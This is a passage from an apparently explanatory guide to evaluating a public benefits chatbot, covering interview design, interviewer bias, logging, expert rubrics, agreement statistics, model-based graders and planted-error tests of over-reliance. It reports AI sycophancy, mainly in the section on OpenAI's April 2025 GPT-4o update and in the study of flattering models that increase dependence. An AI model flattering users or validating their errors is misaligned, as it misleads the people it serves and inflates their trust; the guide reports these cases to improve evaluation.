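Interviewees may also use the researcher's terms in different senses. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had built multi-agent systems and used them in their own work. In these systems, several language-model agents divide up a task and pass messages to one another. Eight of the employees had technical jobs, and five had roles such as design or product management. The interviewers asked them to recall how they had built and used the systems, and to explain multi-agent AI in their own words. Three researchers spent seven weeks refining the codes for nine hours of recordings.

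One participant defined transparency as telling users what the tool can't do. Another wanted open code so that others could reproduce the results, and a third wanted to see at all times what information an agent had when it made a decision. Others described a screen that shows the agents' messages as a group chat, or a log for working out afterwards why something went wrong. Naik and colleagues group these ideas into transparency for developers, users and governance, and note that they can conflict. For example, a full log helps a developer find a fault but would overwhelm most users.

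The catch-22 of the title came from a participant who thought transparency was essential to lasting trust but said that potential adopters first want proof that the system works. By this account, people start asking for transparency once they depend on the tool. Another participant said that developers also usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. Early test sessions may therefore understate how much users will eventually want to know.

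The study covers one company, and its participants are guessing when they say what ordinary users need. But recruiting elsewhere is hard. Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) also contacted 18 people from online communities of AI developers for *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, a closely related study of 13 developers at Microsoft, and one replied.

The variety of answers is a reason to avoid the word "transparent" in session questions. The 13 participants would have understood "Is this chatbot transparent?" in several different ways.

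### How the session changes the answers

Of the things that can distort participants' answers, the researcher's wording is the easiest to fix. *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (2023) used a chatbot interviewer, which at one point told a participant that it completely agreed that AI should not show bias, then asked the next question. Human interviewers do this too, usually to be friendly. *Privacy is the Boring Bit* (2018) avoided yes-or-no questions because they invite people to agree. It also placed privacy among other topics to disguise the survey's focus, because raising the subject can inflate people's concern about it.

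Politeness is harder to deal with. In *Yours is Better!* (2012), Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured it in 450 interviews in Bangalore, India. An interviewer showed each participant a short music video on two identical phones and asked which looked better, or whether they looked the same. She also mentioned that one phone used her new video player. In the first experiment, with 200 people, the two videos were identical, but 103 people preferred the one supposedly playing in the interviewer's player and 41 preferred the other.

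Two women interviewed the participants, one a foreigner and the other from the neighbourhood. Half the participants were students at an elite institute and half drove auto rickshaws (three-wheeled taxis). The foreign interviewer needed a translator to talk to the drivers.

| Interviewer and participants | Preferred her video | Preferred the other | Saw no difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
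| Foreign, with translator; drivers | 35 | 7 | 8 | 5.0 |
| Foreign; students | 25 | 11 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Local; drivers | 19 | 9 | 22 | 2.1 |
| Local; students | 24 | 14 | 12 | 1.7 |

In the second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one video visibly worse by cutting its resolution and halving its frame rate. When the interviewer claimed neither video, 4 of 50 drivers preferred the bad one. When the foreign interviewer said the bad one was hers, 27 of 50 preferred it and 19 preferred the good one. When the local interviewer claimed it, 18 preferred it and 29 preferred the good one. Students were harder to sway, but 10 of 50 chose the bad video when the foreign interviewer claimed it, compared with 1 of 50 when she didn't.

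The rise from 4 to 27 is far too large to be chance, but the lead of 27 to 19 could be, so the experiment doesn't show that drivers as a group would choose the worse product. The foreign interviewer's larger effect could come from her status, the presence of a second person, or both. All the participants were men and both interviewers were women, which may also have mattered.

One student who had watched two identical videos praised the interviewer's player for its better frame rate. Dell and colleagues think that most participants believed what they said, so a detailed and sincere explanation doesn't prove that the opinion is independent of the interviewer. A claimant talking to someone from the city has more reason to be agreeable than the drivers had, because he may think this person has some say over his rent.

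Not every study finds such effects. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* told some of its 2,254 participants what the researchers expected to find. Participants believed this information, but it didn't change their behaviour, judgements or attitudes. They were online, with no interviewer present to please. Working online doesn't always prevent bias from expectations, though. In *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024), people who believed they were testing a keyboard developed through research performed better with it and rated the experience higher. An invitation to try "our advanced new assistant" could have a similar effect even without an interviewer present.

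The main remedy is to have someone participants don't associate with the tool run the sessions. *Dynamic Program Slices Change How Developers Diagnose Gradual Run-Time Type Errors* (2025) cites Dell and colleagues as its reason for keeping participants away from the tool's designers. A small team may have no such person. In *Study of the Use of Property Probes in an Educational Setting* (2025), the researchers tested their own tool on students who knew it was theirs, so the researcher whom the students knew least well led the interviews and asked directly what worked badly. Dell and colleagues also recommend narrowing the social gap between interviewer and participant, asking for facts rather than opinions, and checking what people say against other data. When a team compares two versions of a tool, the interviewer shouldn't reveal which one is new, and ideally shouldn't know.

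A test session usually covers someone's first hour with a tool, so novelty distorts their answers. In the diary study by Volpato and colleagues, half the participants recalled how they had felt about chatbots before using them regularly for support, and some had been sceptical. Eleven later used them frequently or felt close to them, and one said that after six months she started conversations almost automatically. A first session can't show whether that will happen with the benefits chatbot, but evaluators can find out by running a second session after a few weeks of real use or by holding sessions with people who already use it.

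Low stakes also make people less likely to check answers. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 users, people often verified answers that mattered to them personally or professionally but typically accepted answers to minor questions unchecked. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) reports a similar pattern from interviews, even among people who described themselves as broadly trusting. Participants given an invented problem may therefore check less than they would with a problem of their own, but having a researcher watch them may make them check more. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the share of participants who check answers in a session is a poor estimate of the share who will do so in real use.

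### A plan for 60 minutes

The plan below is for a claimant testing the benefits chatbot. The researcher did not build it, and says so.

| Minutes | Activity | What the researcher says |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Welcome and consent | "I didn't build this chatbot, so you can be as blunt as you like. We're testing it, not you, and nothing you say will affect your benefits." |
| 5–11 | Expectations before use | "Tell me about the last time you had to find something out about a benefit." "What do you expect this chatbot to help with?" "Where do you think its answers come from?" |
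| 11–14 | Practice in thinking aloud | "Please look up tomorrow's first bus into town, and say whatever goes through your mind as you do it." |
| 14–27 | The participant's own task | "Now use the chatbot for something you really want to know. Stop when you would stop at home." |
| 27–39 | A set task | "Imagine your working hours fell last month. Find out whether you can get help with your rent." Then: "What would you do next?" |
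| 39–51 | Sources, limits and data use | "Where did this answer come from, as far as you can tell?" "What wouldn't you use this for?" "What do you think happens to what you typed?" "Show me how you'd find out." |
| 51–56 | Looking back | "What worked badly?" "Was there a point where you weren't sure about an answer? Tell me about it." |
| 56–60 | Debrief | "We prepared the answer about rent in advance. Before you act on anything you read today, please check it with an adviser. Here's the number." |

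Participants have to be asked what they expect of the tool before they use it, because people who have seen a tool work tend to remember having expected it. They then do a task of their own before the one the researcher sets, so that a strange answer in the researcher's task can't make them suspicious of everything after it. Their own task is also the only part of the hour where the answer really matters to them. Some people will arrive without a question, so it helps to ask for one when booking the session.

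The researcher needs to say very little during the tasks. "What would you do next?" is a better question than "Would you check that?", which hints that checking is the right thing to do. If a participant says they would open the link, the researcher waits to see whether they do. If they ask whether the answer is right, the researcher can reply, "What would you do if I weren't here?" If they go quiet, asking "What are you looking at?" will get them talking again, though waiting ten seconds often works too.

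Questions about data use come late so that they don't prime participants to think about privacy, which Cao and colleagues and the 2018 privacy survey also tried to avoid. Participants will already have thought about privacy a little, because the consent form has to say what happens to the recording. The questions in this part record what people believe about sources and limits. Testing whether they have understood an explanation requires separate comprehension tasks.

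A list of possible checks should also come at the end, because someone who reads it before the tasks will know what a conscientious participant is supposed to do. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) has a good list, which covers how often people look an answer up online, review the sources, compare several chatbots or ask someone with expertise.

### Live or fixed output

In this plan, participants' own tasks use live output, which the chatbot generates during the session. The set task uses fixed output, an answer the team saved earlier and shows to everyone.

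With live output, participants see what users will see in practice. The output responds to their wording and follow-up questions, and it can fail in ways nobody planned. But it also differs between participants. Suppose the chatbot mishandles a question about lodgers in three runs out of ten, and twelve participants ask it. On average, three or four of them will read a wrong answer. If those participants are warier than the others, the team can't tell whether the wrong answer made them wary or they were warier to begin with.

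With fixed output, all twelve participants read the same words, so the team can compare screen-reader users with sighted users, or an answer with sources against one without. The team can also plant an error to see whether participants notice it. But somebody has to choose the answer, and developers are likely to choose a good one. A fairer way is to run the question twenty times, have someone who knows the rules sort the results, and pick a typical one.

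Fixed output also fails when a participant asks a follow-up question that nobody prepared for. One compromise is to fix only the first answer, place it in the conversation history, and let the live model respond from there. Participants then start from the same text, though the model's later answers will differ.

### What to log

Because live answers vary, the log may be the only evidence of what a participant saw. It should contain:

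- the exact version of the model, since a provider can point a general name at a newer model halfway through a study, and any settings that control random variation
- the developers' instructions to the model, and the documents the tool retrieved, with their dates
- every prompt and every output in full, with times, including answers the participant discarded
- links opened, text copied and switches to other windows
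- the researcher's own words, because a leading question is invisible in a log of the participant's answers

These records let the team work out whether a wrong income limit came from an outdated page or from the model misreading a current one. For a multi-agent tool, the log also needs to include the messages between agents, which developers in the study by Naik and colleagues wanted for the same reason.

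When people bring their own questions, the log will contain real incomes, addresses and family troubles. Volpato and colleagues ran their diaries and transcripts through anonymisation software, searched by hand for remaining identifiers, then gave each participant ten days to request further removals. A benefits team would need to take at least as much care and set a date for deleting the recordings.

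## Testing answers with subject-matter experts

Recordings of sessions with claimants don't show which of the benefits chatbot's answers were wrong, so the team also needs people who know the rules. If one adviser merely skims the transcripts, the team learns only what that adviser happened to notice. A more dependable procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose cases from real queries.
2. Have experts write a reference answer for each case, or agree on one.
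3. Draft a rubric, which is a set of criteria with a description of what earns each score.
4. Have at least two experts rate the tool's answers independently, without knowing which version of the tool produced them.
5. Bring the experts together to discuss their disagreements.
6. Revise the rubric.
7. Rate again, using new answers.

### Cases and reference answers

Notes from the phone line and emails to the advice centre are better sources of test questions than the developers' imagination. In a random sample of them, each type of question will appear about as often as people ask it. The team can add rare cases in which a mistake would do serious harm, such as an eviction notice, but it should score these separately so that the overall result still reflects ordinary use.

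Real queries can be hard to get. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that 13 of the 17 sets of participants in a Singapore pilot found it a major challenge to get the right test data. Privacy is one reason. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot that advises instructors on teaching. The team wanted to record real consultations but decided against it because recording might have changed the conversations and put instructors off. It then staged four conversations, which were too few and took too long to clean up. Finally, it had a language model play an instructor asking for help, and 18 teaching experts typed replies. This produced more than 130 dialogues in which real experts answered invented questions.

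Experts should write the reference answer before they see the chatbot's, because a fluent answer is easy to agree with. A list of required points works better than a sample paragraph, since many wordings can be right. Each point needs a date and the rule it is based on, so that the team knows when to update it.

A good reference answer can reduce the need for expert raters. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two researchers rated a model's answers to legal questions with the official answer and the relevant documents beside them. Their ratings agreed almost perfectly, and according to the paper, the task didn't require specialised legal expertise. But a mistake in the reference answer will affect every rating that relies on it.

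### A rubric for the benefits chatbot

| Criterion | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Every rule and figure matches the reference answer | A slip that wouldn't change what the claimant does | A wrong rule, figure or conclusion |
| Complete | Covers every point that affects the claim | Leaves out a useful detail | Leaves out a condition that could change the outcome |
| Safe to act on | A claimant who follows it loses nothing | The claimant could lose time | The claimant could lose money, a home or a legal right |
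| Supported by its source | The linked page states every claim | The linked page states only the main claim | The linked page doesn't state the main claim |

An answer can do well on one criterion and badly on another. The chatbot can repeat the linked page exactly and still give the wrong limit if the page is out of date. "You can appeal" may be correct, but it isn't safe to act on if it leaves out the claimant's one-month deadline.

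The fourth criterion needs careful wording because, as the AI Verify Foundation points out, a measure of this kind can check whether the source supports an answer or only whether the source doesn't contradict it. An invented phone number would fail the first check but pass the second. The pilot also showed why teams shouldn't simply add up the points. In a summary of a colonoscopy report, a wrong number of polyps can be a "deal-breaker" that invalidates the whole summary. Likewise, a chatbot answer that scores zero for correctness or safety should fail overall.

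### Rating, discussing and rating again

Experts should rate answers alone, so that a senior colleague can't sway the others. They also shouldn't know which tool or version wrote an answer. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), psychiatrists knew that language models had written all the answers, but not which model had written each one. Any general dislike of AI would therefore have affected the ratings of both tools.

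In the discussion, each expert explains their score before anyone tries to resolve the disagreement. Sometimes one expert has overlooked a sentence, but often the experts have read the rubric differently, and its wording has to change. The next round should use new answers, because two people who have just argued over an answer will probably agree on it the second time.

Community Legal Education Ontario (CLEO), a Canadian legal-information group, went through more than twenty such rounds of testing in about a year. Bornmann, Hills and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI*, describe CLEO's tool, which turns people's answers to an online interview into a clearer affidavit, a written statement for a court. Testers compared each draft line by line with a benchmark affidavit and scored the draft from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.25, on structure, accuracy, argumentative strength, clarity and omissions.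 For accuracy, a draft received 0 if it had three or more major inconsistencies, 0.25 if it had one or two, and 0.5 if it had only minor ones that left the facts of the case intact. When six law students joined in May 2025, weekly calibration meetings became central to the work, and the team used them to align scores and improve the rubric.

Scoring the criteria separately showed that the drafts were consistently clearer and more persuasive than the old ones, but that the tool sometimes dropped or altered facts that could matter to the case. A single overall score could have hidden these errors, since better writing would have made up for missing facts.

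The top two accuracy scores in CLEO's rubric are still too similar. "All claims substantiated and aligned with benchmark" earns 0.75, while "perfect accuracy, no inconsistencies" earns 1, and two raters would probably struggle to tell these apart reliably. The test cases were also hypothetical, and law students may miss things that a family lawyer would catch.

### Criteria that shift as experts read

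People may need to change a rubric partway through grading because they can't foresee all their criteria. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this problem criteria drift. They watched nine industry practitioners grade the output of a model that, in most cases, extracted names and other entities from tweets. The practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them at first failed any output that contained an item other than a proper noun, but after seeing more output, they wanted to pass it if most of the items were proper nouns. One of the two twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

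Experts who add a criterion to the rubric have usually learned something, but they may relax one only because they have got used to the tool. For example, an adviser who has read thirty answers without an appeal deadline may stop marking answers down for leaving it out. The team shouldn't drop a requirement just because the chatbot never meets it. They should keep every version of the rubric with the reason for each change, and have the experts re-rate early answers under the final version.

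Experts also find it easier to react to output than to write criteria from nothing. In the ethnography by Szymanski and colleagues, the developers drafted criteria from online advice on good practice, but these were generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops with two experts each, who edited the draft and compared real chatbot answers with automated scores. The comparison exposed unclear wording, but the experts made only small changes because they couldn't immediately see how an edit would affect the scores. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), experts instead comment freely on answers. A language model then matches their comments to a draft rubric and adds a criterion only where the comments reveal a gap. This spares experts the drafting, though they should still check that the new wording matches what they meant.

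### Measuring agreement between two experts

Suppose two advisers each read the same 50 chatbot answers and accept or reject every one.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 34 | 5 | 39 |
| A rejects | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 13 | 50 |

They agree on 34 + 8 = 42 answers, so raw agreement is 42/50 = 0.84. But both advisers accept most answers, so they would often agree even if they decided at random. Adviser A accepts 78% of the answers and B accepts 74%. If their decisions had nothing to do with each other, the expected agreement would be

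0.78 × 0.74 + 0.22 × 0.26 ≈ 0.63

Cohen's kappa measures how far the advisers got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.84 − 0.634) / (1 − 0.634) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and a negative value means less than chance. Researchers usually call 0.56 moderate agreement. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only 50 answers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.8.

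In *Beyond Case Law*, researchers who had the official answers reached 0.88. Experts often do worse without such answers. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts who scored conversations for skills such as conflict resolution reached only 0.45 to 0.64 after several rounds of calibration.

Kappa depends on the mix of answers as well as on the experts. Suppose the advisers again agree on 42 of 50 answers, but this time they accept all 42, and each rejects four answers that the other accepts. Expected agreement rises to about 0.85 and kappa falls to −0.09, although they disagree as often as before. The low kappa is partly informative, because the advisers haven't agreed on a single bad answer. But any tool that is mostly right will tend to produce low kappas. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) reports a second measure alongside kappa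 for this reason. Publishing the full table is simpler and lets readers see where the advisers agreed and disagreed.

The rating scale also affects measured agreement. *RECITE* (2026) compared an automated grader with ten experts and got a kappa of 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 4, but 0.29 for yes-or-no judgements of the same kind of output. The first figure includes partial credit for near misses, which isn't possible with yes-or-no judgements.

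### What low agreement can mean

If kappa is low and the mix of answers doesn't explain it, the cases may lack information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by physicians on a model's answers to health questions. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a question multiplied the odds of a split by about 2.5, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. So if two advisers disagree about a rent question, it's worth checking whether the question includes who lives in the household. This won't resolve every disagreement, since missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

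Experts may also disagree about what a good answer is. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers from four models on eight factors, after a 90-minute calibration session. The study used the intraclass correlation to measure agreement, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, whereas researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers involving hallucinations, suicidal thoughts and self-harm, where a team would most want them to agree.

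Interviews helped to explain the split. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5 for respecting the limits of AI, because they didn't remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. An average of their scores wouldn't reflect either psychiatrist's judgment.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve such disagreements. They are probably right about disagreements over values, but a better rubric could still isolate those. Two psychiatrists could check the items "says that it is an AI" and "suggests professional help" with few disputes. The team would then have to decide openly whether to require one or both, instead of relying on an average score.

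High agreement doesn't prove that the experts are right, either. If the income limit changed last week and neither adviser has heard, they will agree on the wrong figure.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Experts can notice a fault before anyone has a criterion for it. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's automated evaluations had generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

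OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The company describes the release as "the wrong call" and says the testers had noticed something its other measurements missed. It has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when the metrics look good.

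Asking more users whether they liked the update would probably not have helped, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the update's extra training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem. The testers judged the model against a written description of how it should behave, so they could mark down an answer even if it was pleasant.

The episode is limited evidence for expert testing because the testers were experienced model designers, not specialists in a field such as medicine. They had worried about tone and style, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also doesn't say how often testers have felt something was off about an update that proved harmless. A team can't hold back every release over a vague feeling, but it can ask the tester which answers caused it, look for similar ones, and write a criterion for them. OpenAI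 had no test for sycophancy in its release process at the time and added one afterwards.

### What experts overlook

An adviser rating 50 answers reads every sentence because that's her task, and she knows from the rubric and reference answer what to look for. Her ratings measure what an answer contains, which may be very different from what a claimant understands from it.

Experts' knowledge also makes it harder for them to notice confusing passages. If the chatbot says that a "non-dependant" may reduce the payment, the adviser knows that this means an adult who lives in the home, such as a grown-up son. A claimant may think it means someone who doesn't need support, and leave the son out. The adviser would still mark the answer correct and complete. Some experts do think about their readers. In a comparison described below, dietitians and psychologists often preferred short answers in plain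 words, but they were still guessing what would confuse someone else.

The remedy is to show claimants answers that experts have rated highly and ask them what they would do next. Expert review is also weak evidence of how experts would behave as users, since they can keep relying on a tool they have come to trust less.

### How well model-based graders match experts

Because experts are slow and expensive, many teams have a language model apply the rubric. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, tested this with ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and GPT-4. For each of 25 questions in the relevant field, they chose the better of two answers. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, while chance would give 50%. Instructing it to act as an expert added four percentage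 points. It agreed with lay users 80% of the time. In its explanations, it often overlooked harmful advice that the experts had flagged, and it tended to prefer more detailed answers.

Newer AI graders come closer to matching expert judgment. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and GPT-6 Astra scored 72 research ideas, and the model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another, while weaker models did worse. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) found that graders of health conversations still fell slightly short of the agreement between physicians. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two models' ratings of chatbots' emotional support came close to the average of two experts' ratings, which is easier to match than one expert's ratings because averaging removes some individual quirks.

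| Answers graded | Measure | Grader with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet advice (Szymanski and colleagues) | Same choice | 64% | 75% |
| Mental health advice (Szymanski and colleagues) | Same choice | 60% | 72% |
| Emotional support (*What Users Cannot See*) | Weighted kappa | 0.63–0.72 | 0.40–0.80 |
| Health conversations (*JHealthBench-L*) | F1 score | 0.67 | 0.73 |
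| Research ideas (*InsightPro*) | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.57 |

These averages hide a weakness in judging soundness and correctness. In *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra matched the experts on every dimension except soundness. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tested a chatbot on student policies, had GPT-5.4 grade answers from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4's kappa with human raters was 0.40 for whether the retrieved text supported an answer, but only 0.14 for whether the answer was correct. A model grader can compare an answer with a supplied text, but it may lack the knowledge to judge correctness, and teams usually want an expert for that knowledge.

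Graders also err in different directions. The one in *Unjamming Deferrals* was more generous than people, as was CLEO's at first. Afrasyab had four models judge whether chatbots responded properly to health questions with missing information. They approved 66% to 84% of 50 answers, while one clinician approved 52% and another 70%. Graders also tended to favour models from their own company. The grader in *Beyond Case Law*, however, was stricter than the human raters, and the one in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) was far too strict. It rated 44% of 120 clinical answers unsafe, while a majority of the clinicians rated only 6.7% unsafe.

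Those percentages come to about 53 answers and 8 answers, and the 53 included all 8. The grader was useless for estimating how often the tool is unsafe, but it was quite good as a filter, because clinicians who read only the flagged answers would have skipped more than half of the set without missing any unsafe ones. Still, 8 cases are too few to show that the grader would rarely miss an unsafe answer.

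A team therefore has to check its grader against its own experts, counting the bad answers the grader passes and the good ones it fails. The check should use the tool's own output. *BenGER* (2026) found that a grader could stand in for an expert on German legal problems when people had written the solutions, but not when models had. The grader also needs to see the evidence. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, inserted errors into records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. Graders that saw only the final answer couldn't detect errors that left it unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct cases. Adding a rule-based checker with access to the full health record raised detection to 97%. For the benefits chatbot, a few lines of code can compare the income limit in an answer with the current one, without a language model.

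### How the Singapore pilot used experts

Testers in the Singapore pilot combined model-based graders (14 use cases), human reviewers (13) and rule-based checks (10), according to the AI Verify Foundation. The human reviewers judged small, specialised tests and checked the automated scores.

Changi General Hospital was testing a tool that summarises medical reports and recommends when patients should come back for monitoring. A designated medical practitioner took part, and human experts set the correct facts and recommendations for the test records. The tester first compared the tool's final recommendations with the experts'. It then also checked the facts the tool had extracted, and ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline. With the extra checks, the hospital could tell whether a bad recommendation came from misreading the report or from misapplying the guideline.

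Across the pilot, experts helped choose which risks to test, define the measures, label the data, check the graders and interpret the results. The AI Verify Foundation concludes that organisations accept in principle that they need experts but underestimate how much work the experts will have to do. The team in the ethnography by Szymanski and colleagues had the same problem. Its experts found reading whole conversations and justifying every score so tedious that the developers took over the rating, reasoning that they had learned how the experts would judge.

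That substitution is risky because developers who share the experts' vocabulary may still lack their knowledge. It's better to plan for the experts' time. If each adviser needs six minutes per answer, two advisers rating 50 answers need ten hours in total for each round, not counting discussion. A city that can't spare that much time can have its advisers rate 20 answers per round, or make expert scoring part of the work before release, as the British government did with GOV.UK Chat.

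## Checking whether users' trust is justified

Once experts have marked which of the benefits chatbot's answers are wrong, the team can check whether claimants trust the correct ones. Users' trust ratings can't replace this step, because users may also give high ratings to answers that are pleasant or that contain errors nobody noticed.

Flattery can lead users to trust a chatbot more than they should. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a model that either endorsed what they had done or didn't. People with the flattering model trusted it more, rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or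 make amends.

No one had established who was right in these quarrels, so some of the flattered participants may have deserved the support. But in a companion experiment, 804 people read about conflicts in which online readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, and flattery shifted opinions roughly twice as far. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment when they published the work in *Science*. Asking participants whether the chatbot was objective would not have exposed the problem, because they considered the flattering and balanced answers equally neutral, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026).

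Trust ratings respond to errors, but only to those that people notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an AI model's moral verdict on a pictured situation, along with its reasoning, which often contained an error the researchers had inserted. Average trust was 3.23 out of 7 when the reasoning was sound, 2.33 when it contradicted itself, and 2.86 when it left out an important step, which most people didn't notice. Trust ratings also correlated strongly (0.82) with people's agreement with the verdict. This correlation may be lower for questions about benefits, where people have fewer opinions of their own to compare with the answer.

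### What a trust questionnaire measures

Researchers often measure trust with a questionnaire that others have validated. Validation usually starts with internal consistency, which is how closely people's answers to the different items agree. The common measure is Cronbach's alpha, which for two items with equal spread is

α = 2r / (1 + r)

where r is the correlation between them. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, report an alpha of 0.89 for two questions about participants' confidence in their own work, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.80. People who gave one question a high score usually did the same for the other. Alpha doesn't tell us whether their confidence was justified.

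Making a scale more consistent can remove something worth measuring. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured trust with the Trust in Explainable AI scale but, following earlier advice, dropped the item "I am wary of the AI" because the scale is more consistent without it. But a benefits adviser may reasonably trust a chatbot with simple questions and still be wary of it. Because the item is worded in the opposite direction, it also helps to identify people who agree with everything. A team can leave the item out of the average score but still ask it and analyse the answers separately.

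A questionnaire also needs to predict what people do. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested two interfaces on the same 26 people. With the ordinary interface, people who reported more trust also left more of the AI's text unedited (a correlation of 0.57), but with the new one the correlation was 0.06. Both figures are imprecise with so few people, but they suggest that a scale that predicts behaviour in one tool may not do so in another.

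General questions about trust are hard to interpret because people may have different tasks in mind. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students, who gave ChatGPT some of their lowest trust ratings for generating citations. Yet students' confidence in its references was the strongest correlate of their overall trust in ChatGPT. Bouyzourn and Birch interpret this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. But people who like ChatGPT may rate it highly for everything, and the survey didn't record whether anyone checked a reference. One of the four students they interviewed had checked, found that the references didn't exist, and stopped trusting ChatGPT with complex work. A low rating from him would look the same on the survey as one from a student with no such experience.

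Small samples also make average ratings imprecise. If ratings on a seven-point scale vary as much as they did in the PaperTrail study, the average from 12 people has a margin of error of about 0.8 points. A team with 12 participants will learn more by asking each of them what they would trust the chatbot to do, then watching what they do with a wrong answer.

### Planting errors

When the output is fixed in advance, the team can plant errors instead of waiting for the tool to make them. The best errors to plant are those experts have already found in the tool's real answers.

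*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* planted errors in three kinds of task, each giving participants a different way to catch them. Participants ranked survival equipment using their general knowledge, summarised an article they had in front of them, and planned a trip to Copenhagen, for which they could search the web. Planting errors in this way also works for the benefits chatbot.

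| Planted error | Example | How a claimant could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated figure | Last year's income limit | By opening the linked page |
| Omission | No mention of the one-month deadline for an appeal | By opening the linked page, or by knowing that appeals have deadlines |
| Wrong assumption | Treats a claimant with a lodger as living alone | By comparing the answer with their own household |
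| Contradiction | Gives a weekly limit of 400, then accepts an income of 450 | By reading the answer carefully |

Each kind of error needs testing, because people notice some kinds more often than others. When Park and colleagues asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error, participants said yes for 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the omissions. A team that plants only contradictions would therefore overestimate how often its users notice errors. Participants also said yes for 15.5% of the sound reasoning, so some of the apparent catches were probably guesses. Confident wording made people less likely to report an error, so the wrong answers in a test should be worded as confidently as the right ones.

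An expert should read every planted answer to confirm that it contains the intended mistake and no others. In the study by Park and colleagues, 3.3% of the edited texts contained a second, accidental error. The team also has to decide how the chatbot will respond if a participant challenges it. In the study with the survival equipment, the researchers instructed the model to defend its mistakes. This makes the test hard, but if the real chatbot would back down when questioned, the test version should too.

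Participants shouldn't learn beforehand which answers are wrong, or how many. Researchers should plant errors only in invented scenarios, since a participant might act on a wrong answer about their own rent. At the end, the researcher goes through every error with the participant and gives the correct information.

### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

For each answer, the researcher records whether the participant checks or changes it, and whether they finally accept or reject it. A participant who opens the link, misreads it and keeps the wrong limit has both checked and accepted the answer. A change counts as rejecting the chatbot's answer if it corrects the limit, and as accepting it if the mistake remains, as when the participant only tidies the wording.

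Suppose 12 participants each see the same eight answers, five right and three wrong. That makes 96 decisions:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 51 (appropriate) | 9 (under-reliance) | 60 |
| Answer wrong | 21 (over-reliance) | 15 (appropriate) | 36 |
| Total | 72 | 24 | 96 |

Participants accepted a wrong answer (over-reliance) in 21 of 36 cases, or 58%, and rejected a right one (under-reliance) in 9 of 60 cases, or 15%. They accepted 75% of all answers, but the acceptance rate alone doesn't measure how well they chose. They made the appropriate decision in 66 of 96 cases (69%), compared with the 63% they would have achieved by accepting every answer.

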